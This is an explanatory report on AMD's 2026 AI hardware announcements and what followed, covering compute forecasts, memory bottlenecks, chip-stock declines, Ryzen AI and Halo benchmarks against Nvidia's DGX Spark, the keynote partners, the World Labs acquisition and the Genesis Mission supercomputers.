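However, AI services could grow as much as AMD expects with fewer than 10 yottaflops if chip designers keep improving memory and networks faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI also estimated how much agent work the world's chips can do, taking account of memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit arithmetic. This fits the earlier finding that memory usually limits text generation.

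Orders are weaker evidence for the forecast. If the 14 gigawatts that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic may buy from AMD were all Helios racks, they would provide about 0.17 yottaflops, less than 2% of the 10 yottaflops forecast. Faster chips would raise that share, and Nvidia and Google sell far more than AMD. But buyers have not yet ordered most of the compute the forecast requires.

### Memory, money and the fall in chip shares

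Even with enough demand and electricity, the supply of parts could limit growth. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified HBM and advanced packaging, rather than the processor dies, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The 248 million GPUs in the Helios example would need almost 3 billion stacks of HBM4, totaling 107 million terabytes, compared with 1.6 million terabytes for 20 million H100s. AMD evidently became more concerned about memory supply during the year. Its January press release listed materials and manufacturing equipment among its business risks, and the July version added "memory supply".

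Financing is at least as uncertain. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Growth that fast can't last until 2030, though it makes a hundredfold expansion look easy. Four more years of it would take Anthropic's computing spending from $40 billion a year to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of the US economy.

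OpenAI's growth may already have stalled. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target. That revenue still makes the first gigawatt of AMD racks look affordable, but it is a poor basis for a forecast that depends on customers buying more every year.

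Investors had started to doubt the spending well before that report. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost 15% in October and 12% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen more than 10% two months in a row, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. On 4 December the index fell another 6.4%, leaving it 36% below its June record, and AMD's shares fell 8%.

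It was also still about 32% higher than at the end of 2025, so investors hadn't turned against AI chips altogether. Share prices are also a poor guide to how many chips companies will install in 2030. But when investors are nervous, cloud companies and AI developers find it harder to borrow or sell shares, which is how they pay for part of their data centers. A year or two of slower building would be enough to miss the date. If capacity grew by only 1.5 times in two of the five years and by 2.5 times in the other three, the world would have about 3.5 yottaflops by AMD's count instead of 10.

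## What did AMD announce for PCs and edge devices?

AMD's PC announcements at CES were mostly faster or cheaper versions of chips it already sold. The Ryzen AI 400 laptop processors were almost the same as the chips they replaced. The Ryzen AI Halo, a small desktop computer for AI developers, used a processor that other companies had sold in similar machines for about a year. Halo reached its first buyers a few days late, and high memory prices then reduced PC sales.

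The table combines the specifications that AMD (2026) published for the show with later prices and dates.

| Product | Main specifications | Availability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 400 | 4 to 12 cores, NPU of 50 to 60 TOPS | Laptops from January 2026, desktops due in the second quarter | Depends on the PC |
| Ryzen AI PRO 400 | 6 to 12 cores, same NPUs, security and management features for companies | Due in the first quarter | Depends on the PC |
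| Ryzen AI Max+ 392 and 388 | 12 and 8 cores, large GPU, up to 128 GB of memory | Due in the first quarter | AMD hoped for PCs at $1,000 to $1,500 |
| Ryzen AI Halo | 16 cores, large GPU, 128 GB of memory, 2 TB drive | July 2026 | $3,999 |
| Ryzen AI Embedded P100 and X100 | CPU, GPU and NPU for cars, medical devices and robots | X100 launched in July 2026 | – |

### What a neural processing unit does

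A neural processing unit (NPU) is a small AI accelerator on the same chip as a PC's CPU and graphics processor. Like an Instinct GPU, it multiplies matrices, but it uses only a few watts, so it can run for hours on a battery. AMD's design, XDNA 2, is a grid of small processors that each have their own memory and pass data directly to their neighbors. Keeping data within the grid saves power because fetching a number from main memory takes far more energy than multiplying it.

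The NPU suits jobs that run constantly while the user does something else, such as blurring the background of a video call, removing microphone noise, or captioning and translating speech. Microsoft reserves some Windows AI features for Copilot+ PCs, which need an NPU of at least 40 TOPS.

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. Notebookcheck's *AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 470* lists the precision as INT8, which means 8-bit whole numbers. An MI455X does about 335 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a 60-TOPS NPU. Like AMD's petaflops figures, TOPS figures are theoretical peaks.

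In its keynote release, AMD credited the whole Ryzen AI 400 range with 60 TOPS, but only the top model of each series, the HX 475 and the HX PRO 475, reaches that figure. The HX 470 models have 55 TOPS and the others 50.

The extra TOPS can shorten the time an NPU needs to process a long prompt or an image, but they don't make a chatbot write faster. The fastest memory these laptops support carries about 137 gigabytes per second. For a dense model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, each token takes:

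- 4 gigabytes ÷ 137 gigabytes per second ≈ 29 milliseconds to read the parameters
- 16 billion operations ÷ 60 TOPS ≈ 0.3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic

The laptop therefore produces at most 34 tokens per second, whether its NPU has 50 TOPS or 60.

### Is the Ryzen AI 400 a new design?

The Ryzen AI 400 is a slightly faster version of the Ryzen AI 300, with the same Zen 5 cores, graphics architecture and XDNA 2 NPU. The Decoder attributed the improvements mostly to higher clock speeds and faster memory. The PRO models use the same silicon with business features enabled, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Reveals New Ryzen AI 400 Series, Ryzen AI Max+* (2026).

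Independent tests confirm this. Notebookcheck's *Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 vs. Ryzen AI 9 HX 370* compared a small Bosgame desktop PC with the new chip against more than 20 computers with the old one.

| Test | HX 470 | HX 370, average | HX 370, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall CPU rating | 83.5 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| Cinebench R23, all cores | 23,997 | 20,658 | 23,902 |
| Cinebench R23, one core | 2,091 | 2,011 | 2,049 |
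| Geekbench 6.7, all cores | 15,842 | 14,644 | 16,311 |

The HX 470's overall rating is 7% above the HX 370's average, but the best HX 370 machine scored slightly higher. The single-core result is probably the fairest measure of the chip itself, because one busy core rarely strains the cooling. The HX 470 beats the best HX 370 by 2% on that test, about as much as expected from raising the top clock speed from 5.1 to 5.2 gigahertz.

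The choice of computer affects performance much more than the choice between the two generations. In July, Notebookcheck's *Our first AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX Pro 470 benchmarks are in* reported that a Dell laptop with the PRO version scored 18,834 in the all-core Cinebench test, only 2% more than a Lenovo laptop with the older PRO chip. The Bosgame PC, with essentially the same processor as the Dell, beat it by 27%. The Dell's graphics were about 20% slower than the Lenovo's. Notebookcheck called the new chip "little more than a rebrand" and advised buyers to save money with the old one.

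### A 128-billion-parameter model on a desk

The Ryzen AI Max+ chips, code-named Strix Halo, have a much larger GPU than the Ryzen AI 400 and up to 128 gigabytes of unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share. An ordinary PC graphics card has its own memory, usually no more than 32 gigabytes, and slows down badly when a model doesn't fit in that memory.

The 392 and 388 have fewer CPU cores than the 16-core Max+ 395 but keep its full GPU. AMD developed them because customers asked for gaming chips, according to The Decoder. Existing devices in the series cost around $2,000, and AMD's Rahul Tikoo suggested that the new chips could lower that to between $1,000 and $1,500. A PC at that price is unlikely to have 128 gigabytes of memory, so it would not suit buyers who want to run large AI models.

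AMD advertised the new chips for models of up to 128 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 64 of the 128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves half for conversations, Windows and other programs. AMD claimed that Halo, with the same amount of memory, supports models of up to 200 billion parameters. At the same precision, a model that size would take up 100 gigabytes. AMD's *How To Run OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B Models* lists 96 gigabytes of dedicated graphics memory for the Max+ 395, so the model would barely fit, if at all.

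Fitting a model into memory doesn't make it fast enough to use. Halo's memory makes 8 billion transfers per second of 32 bytes each, or 256 gigabytes per second. For one user, the upper limit at 4 bits is:

- for a dense model, 256 ÷ 64 = 4 tokens per second
- for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5 billion of its parameters per token, 256 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 100 tokens per second

Four tokens are about three words, so the dense model would generate text more slowly than most people read. A single MI455X could run the same model at up to 364 tokens per second.

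Real speeds are lower than the theoretical limit. In the hobbyist tests in stampby's *STRIX HALO BENCHMARKS*, a dense 9-gigabyte model ran at 23.5 tokens per second, 83% of the theoretical 28 for this type of chip. At the same percentage, the dense 128-billion-parameter model would run at 3.3 tokens per second. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* found that even Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 3 bits, produced only six to seven tokens per second.

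OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B is a good test of the second case, since it has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token. In Signal65's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*, it ran at 43 tokens per second in a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. That is less than half the limit, partly because the model stores some parameters in more than 4 bits and the chip also has to read the conversation's KV cache. But it is still fast enough to use comfortably, so the large memory is mainly useful for mixture-of-experts models.

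### Halo and Nvidia's DGX Spark

Nvidia's DGX Spark is a similar desktop machine for AI developers, built around the GB10 chip. Like Halo, it has 128 gigabytes of unified memory, but its memory bandwidth is about 7% higher. Halo went on sale in June at $3,999, $700 less than the Spark (Khullar, 2026, *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo*).

Signal65 timed one step of an agent's work on both machines. The model had already processed 32,000 tokens. It then received another 512 from a tool and wrote 128 in reply.

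| | Halo | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (dense), time to first token | 2.9 s | 0.77 s |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tokens per second after that | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, whole step | 14 s | 12.7 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, time to first token | 1.3 s | 0.41 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, tokens per second after that | 43.3 | 38.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, whole step | 4.3 s | 3.7 s |

Halo generated text slightly faster in this test but took three to four times as long to start. Its weakness is arithmetic speed, which limits how fast a chip can read a prompt. ServeTheHome's *AMD Details Ryzen AI Halo AI Dev Mini-PC* (2026) points out that Halo's GPU lacks the dedicated matrix circuits and the hardware support for FP8 and FP4 that Nvidia's chip has. Processing all 32,000 tokens from the beginning with the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 1.7 quadrillion operations, or at least 29 seconds at the GPU's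 peak of 60 teraflops.

Reviewers disagree about how fast Halo generates text. HotHardware found the two machines about equally fast with most models, although Halo was around 30% slower with GPT-OSS 20B. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review* found it generally slower than machines with the GB10, and in the most extreme tests the first token took two to four minutes. Software presumably explains part of the disagreement, since HotHardware used Ollama and Tom's Hardware ran llama.cpp directly.

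Halo falls further behind the DGX Spark when several people share the machine. StorageReview's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Review* found Halo two to four times slower in most tests with many simultaneous requests, and up to 8.8 times slower when the prompts were long. The DGX Spark also has a 200-gigabit network connection for linking several machines, compared with Halo's 10-gigabit port.

Halo has the better CPU. StorageReview found that it compiled a large program 14% sooner and decompressed files 38% faster. AMD's *Designed for the Agentic Era* argues that CPU speed matters more for agents than tokens per second, and claims up to 34% faster "agent orchestration". That may be true for an agent that spends most of its time running tools, but Halo's slow prompt processing probably cancels the advantage for one that keeps reading long files.

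AMD also promoted Halo for its software, since the hardware was not new. Halo comes with AI programs already installed, step-by-step guides and a choice of Windows or Linux, whereas the DGX Spark runs only Linux. But when Tom's Hardware tried to run a popular Qwen model in the installed version of vLLM, the two were incompatible. This is a worse fault than generating slightly fewer tokens per second, because Halo's main attraction is that everything should work from the start.

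Halo met its second-quarter date if the start of sales counts, but not if buyers had to be able to collect one by then. AMD's PC release had planned its "introduction" for that quarter, and the American retailer Micro Center began selling it in June. The keynote release had said it would be "available" in the quarter, but AMD (2026) announced availability on 6 July. According to TweakTown's *AMD's Ryzen AI Halo AI mini PC launches in the US* (2026), Micro Center expected to have machines ready for collection by 10 July. Buyers therefore waited at most about ten days longer than AMD had promised.

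### The embedded chips

In January, AMD introduced the Ryzen AI Embedded P100 and X100 series. Embedded processors go into products that aren't sold as computers, such as car dashboards and medical scanners, and AMD's intended uses for the new series include humanoid robots. The chips run AI models inside the device, so a robot can respond without waiting for a distant data center.

In July, AMD launched the X100 and Kria AI modules, small boards that carry the chip and that manufacturers can build into their own machines. A development kit for robots combines the CPU, GPU and NPU with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA suits controlling motors because its response time is very predictable, while the other processors interpret camera images and plan movements.

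### What memory prices did to PC sales

Memory prices especially affect a machine that needs 128 gigabytes of memory. They rose so much during 2026 that Nvidia halved the DGX Spark's memory to offer a cheaper version (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*). The 64-gigabyte version started at $4,999, about $300 more than the 128-gigabyte version had cost in the summer (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*).

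The same month, AMD announced a second Halo, which it had planned for the third quarter. It has 192 gigabytes of memory and starts at $7,299, according to *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (Lilly, 2026). *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen™ AI Halo* (Eng, 2026) advertises it for models of up to 300 billion parameters, which take up 150 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Its memory is only 7% faster than the first Halo's, so a dense model of that size would produce fewer than two tokens per second.

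The price increases seem to have helped AMD against Nvidia in this small market. ServeTheHome put other makers' Strix Halo machines at about $3,300 in May, and Tom's Hardware found an ASUS machine with Nvidia's GB10 for $3,999 in July. By 28 November, a GMKtec Strix Halo machine cost $3,499.99 and the ASUS one $5,999, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). The gap had grown from about $700 to $2,500, although the ASUS machine was sold out.

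Expensive memory hurt AMD's PC business as a whole. Revenue from client and gaming products, which include PC processors, graphics cards and chips for game consoles, fell 8% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026. According to Kovar, Su told analysts that PC sales to final buyers had slowed late in the quarter because memory and other components cost more. She expected consumers to be more sensitive to the higher costs than companies.

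AMD is planning for the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. Su expects AMD to do better than the market, partly by selling more to businesses, but a larger share of a shrinking market may still mean lower sales. AMD's data center business probably contributes to the decline, because the same few manufacturers make memory for PCs and for AI accelerators. A single Helios rack has as much memory as 243 of the original Halo machines.

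## Which partners appeared in the keynote, and what followed?

Representatives of nine partner companies, including OpenAI, joined Su on stage, as did Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. In September 2026, AMD agreed to buy one of the nine companies, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion. Lux, a government supercomputer that Su promised for early 2026, opened in November.

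The other eight companies all praised AMD, but none announced an order with a size or a price. Their examples ran on chips older than the MI455X, or on different kinds of AMD chip. The table is based on Rev's transcript.

| Company and speaker | Subject | AMD hardware | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs, Fei-Fei Li | 3D scenes from photographs | MI325X | Demonstration |
| Luma AI, Amit Jain | Video generation | Instinct, model not named | In daily use, larger deployment planned |
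| Liquid AI, Ramin Hasani | Small models for PCs | Ryzen AI | Models released, agent demonstrated |
| Illumina, Jacob Thaysen | DNA sequencing | EPYC and FPGAs | Built into its machines |
| Absci, Sean McClain | Drug design | Moving to the MI355X | In use for research |
| AstraZeneca, Ola Engkvist | Drug discovery | Not named | Joint work under way |
| Blue Origin, John Couluris | Moon lander | Versal | Development computers built |
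| Generative Bionics, Daniele Pucci | Humanoid robot | Ryzen AI Embedded and Versal | Robot shown, production planned |

### What World Labs showed

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, a huge database of pictures that helped make modern AI possible. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs to develop world models. These models learn from video and similar data instead of text, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). They are meant to understand how objects move, such as how a ball bounces, an ability robots will probably need.

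The company's first product, Marble, turns one or a few photographs into a three-dimensional scene. It has to predict what is behind each object and keep the scene consistent, so that a user who walks away and comes back finds the same room.

Li showed a hobbit village made from a handful of images. Her team also photographed AMD's Silicon Valley office with ordinary phones, and Marble recreated it from the photos with its doors, windows and furniture in the right proportions. Marble then redecorated the virtual office in several styles, including an Egyptian one, without changing the layout. Li said such work would normally take months but now took minutes.

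According to Li, one part of the system was running on the MI325X, an older Instinct chip, in less than a week. Over the next few weeks, the engineers made it more than four times as fast. This is good evidence that ROCm can handle an unusual kind of model. But the fourfold gain is over World Labs' own first version, so a buyer can't tell from it whether an Nvidia chip would have been faster.

### AMD's stakes in its guests

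AMD had invested in at least two of the companies on stage. McClain said during the keynote that AMD had invested in Absci about a year earlier. Li and Su didn't mention AMD's stake in World Labs, although AMD was almost certainly a shareholder by then. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* dates its first investment to the startup's Series B round and announces a second in the latest round.

That later round raised $1 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on it. Other investors included Nvidia and the design software company Autodesk.

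Praise between a startup and its investor is weaker evidence than praise from a customer with no such ties. In its press release, AMD called all nine companies partners and did not say which ones it owned shares in. Still, Nvidia had also invested in World Labs, so the startup's engineers presumably had a real choice of chips.

### Why AMD is buying World Labs

AMD and World Labs announced the purchase on 28 September 2026. AMD will pay entirely in its own shares. Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, calls it AMD's second-largest acquisition. Li will become AMD's chief scientist and report to Su, and her colleagues Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall will help her lead the research team. On 3 November, Su still expected the purchase to close by the end of the year, according to Kovar. It needs approval from regulators.

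Su's main reason was that AMD can design better hardware if it understands the models that will run on it. A chip takes years to develop, so its designers have to guess what customers will need when it comes out. Gibson (2026), in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, reports that AMD expects the team to help shape its product plans as AI spreads into robotics and simulation.

AMD also wants to offer customers more models of its own, both open and proprietary. The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026) compares this with Nvidia's practice of selling equipment and services along with its chips. Nvidia had recently agreed to buy Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, for about $13 billion.

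Li was drawn to AMD for computing power, which World Labs needed more of as it grew. World Labs (2026) said the two companies had been working together since 2025, starting with training and inference on AMD's GPUs.

World Labs has about 70 employees, so the price comes to:

$8.2 billion ÷ 70 ≈ $117 million per employee

That is a very high price for advice on chip design, especially since OpenAI's engineers already give AMD feedback. But OpenAI mostly builds language models, and world models may need a different balance of memory and arithmetic. AMD is also getting Marble and the robotics startup SceniX, which World Labs bought in July. The purchase costs AMD's shareholders little, because AMD was worth roughly $1 trillion at the time and the new shares would be about 0.8% of the company.

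If Nvidia has kept its stake in World Labs, it will probably receive some AMD shares in the deal. AMD will also own a company that competes with some of AMD's customers, including Luma AI, which is also trying to build models that simulate the world.

In *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, Singal (2026) expects the purchase to narrow Nvidia's lead "a little", which seems about right. World Labs could improve AMD's chips in a few years, but it won't help AMD build Helios racks faster in 2027.

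### Luma AI and Liquid AI

Luma AI gave the strongest endorsement of Instinct in the keynote apart from OpenAI's. Jain said Luma had chosen AMD in early 2024 and now ran 60% of its inference on AMD's chips. At first his engineers had to adapt their programs heavily, but by January most ran without changes.

Luma's model Ray3 generates video and checks the quality of its draft before finishing it. A version called Ray3 Modify edits existing footage, so a director can film an actor in an empty room and replace the surroundings. Jain said one customer project was a 90-minute film.

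Video needs far more computing than text. By Jain's figures, a ten-second clip takes about 100,000 tokens and a chatbot's answer 200 to 300, so one clip uses as many tokens as 330 to 500 answers. At that rate, a single version of a 90-minute film would take 54 million tokens. Many video models also refine all of a clip's tokens together in repeated passes, so arithmetic limits them more than it limits a chatbot.

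Costs like these give Luma a strong incentive to choose the cheapest chips that work. The 60% share is therefore more convincing than a demonstration, although Jain gave no prices and Luma still ran 40% of its work elsewhere. He planned to expand the partnership about tenfold in 2026 and wanted to use the MI455X, but didn't say how many GPUs that would involve.

Liquid AI, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes models small enough for a laptop or phone. Hasani released LFM2.5 on the day of the keynote, in five versions for text, images, speech and Japanese. It has only 1.2 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 0.6 gigabytes, so a Ryzen AI 400 laptop with the fastest memory could produce at most:

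137 gigabytes per second ÷ 0.6 gigabytes ≈ 228 tokens per second

In the earlier laptop example, the limit for the 8-billion-parameter model was 34. Hasani claimed that LFM2.5 follows instructions better than DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if it does on some tests, a model this small can't store nearly as much knowledge as they can.

He also demonstrated an agent that attended a sales meeting while its owner worked on a spreadsheet, then drafted replies to emails. It did all this without sending data to the cloud. Su asked whether people could trust it, and Hasani answered, "I think." The agent was a reference design for LFM3, a model he promised for later in 2026. Liquid AI was working with Zoom to bring such features to its video calls.

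### Medicine

Thaysen said Illumina's DNA sequencing machines use AMD's EPYC processors and FPGAs every day. This was the most solid example in the medical part of the keynote, because laboratories already rely on these machines. But it didn't involve the Instinct GPUs that AMD was promoting.

Absci uses AI to design new drugs instead of searching for them among existing molecules. McClain said AMD's hardware let Absci screen more than a million candidates in one day. That figure measures computing speed, and only laboratory work and clinical trials can establish the quality of the drugs. Absci was developing treatments for common baldness and for endometriosis, a painful disease that affects about one woman in ten. It was also moving to the MI355X, and McClain expected the chip's larger memory to allow better models.

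AstraZeneca trains generative models on decades of its own experiments. The models assess millions of possible molecules, and chemists test only the most promising. Engkvist said this delivers candidate drugs 50% faster. He credited the gain to a new way of working, which AMD helped the company run on more data. He did not suggest that the gain depends on AMD's chips.

### A moon lander and a robot

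Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, is testing AMD's Versal chips for the flight computer of its MK2 lander. A Versal chip combines ordinary processor cores with an FPGA. Couluris said the chip would save weight and power and withstand the radiation of deep space.

Blue Origin had first discussed the chip with AMD only a few months earlier. By January it had built development computers and used them to simulate a complete moon landing. The lander is supposed to carry astronauts as early as 2028. AI plays a smaller part in the project than the keynote setting suggested, as Couluris described an AI copilot that looks for safe landing sites only as a future step.

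Generative Bionics, a spinoff from an Italian research institute, unveiled a humanoid robot called GENE.01. Pressure sensors across its skin detect when a person leans on it or a worker guides its arm. AMD's embedded chips run the robot and let it react to such contact in time to keep its balance, while AMD's CPUs and GPUs handle simulation and training.

AMD describes GENE.01 as a "concept" on its web page for the show. Pucci planned to start manufacturing the first commercial version in the second half of 2026 and was already working with a steel producer that wanted robots for dangerous places.

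Together, the guests made a good case that AMD's chips can run many kinds of AI. Their stories are poor evidence of whether AMD's hardware is better than Nvidia's, because none of the speakers compared the two with numbers. They also couldn't show that 72 GPUs would work together in a Helios rack, which was the main thing AMD still had to prove.

### The Genesis Mission, Lux and Discovery

The Genesis Mission is a US government program that started in late 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers and scientific data in one system, where AI models propose experiments and learn from the results. Kratsios said the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science within ten years. AMD was among the first companies to join.

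The Genesis Mission grew quickly after the keynote. On 22 July 2026, the US Department of Energy selected the program's first 278 research projects, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐* (2026). National laboratories lead 87 of them and universities lead 168. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the program involves $5 billion.

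AMD's main contribution is two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Bloomberg Government's *AMD and US Department of Energy Enter $1B AI Partnership* (2025) gives their combined value as $1 billion. Even if AMD received all of it, that would be about 6% of its 2025 data center revenue.

| | Lux | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI for science | AI and simulations |
| GPUs | MI355X | MI430X |
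| Promised | Early 2026 | Delivery in 2028 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Running | Not yet delivered |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) said Lux would use HPE servers and Oracle's cloud technology. Lux belongs to the generation before Helios, so AMD could supply GPUs for it without waiting for the new racks.

Lux nevertheless seems to have been late. AMD said in October 2025 that it would be deployed in early 2026, and Su repeated the date at CES. But it first appeared on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, on 16 November 2026, in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Some researchers may have used parts of it earlier, since a computer can run for months before its owner submits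 a result to the ranking.

Lux is a large system that a customer has installed, unlike most of what the guests described. It placed 14th on the TOP500, but that list ranks computers by 64-bit arithmetic, so the ranking is a poor measure of how well Lux does the AI work Oak Ridge wanted it for.

Kratsios also announced that the government would soon ask companies for proposals to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. That could help AMD sell abroad, but he made no promise to AMD in particular.

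### The $150 million education pledge

Kratsios said the White House had collected more than 200 pledges from companies and other organizations to support AI education. AMD's pledge was $150 million to bring AI into more classrooms and communities.

In the same part of her speech, Su said AMD was offering free online AI courses, which it hoped would reach more than 150,000 students in 2026, and had research partnerships with over 800 educational institutions. She didn't say which of these counted toward the $150 million. AMD also didn't specify, in the speech or the press release, how much would be cash and how much would be equipment or computing time, or when it would finish spending it. Without a breakdown or a deadline, outsiders can't easily check whether AMD is keeping the pledge.

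The only payments Su announced on stage were grants of $20,000 each to three teenagers, which total 0.04% of the pledge if they count toward it. The teenagers had won a robotics competition that AMD ran with Hack Club, a network of student programmers. More than 15,000 high school students had signed up. In one weekend, the three winners built a robot arm that serves soft drinks. None of them had trained an AI model before, but they trained the arm's model on MI300X chips in AMD's cloud and ran it on a Ryzen AI laptop with three cameras.
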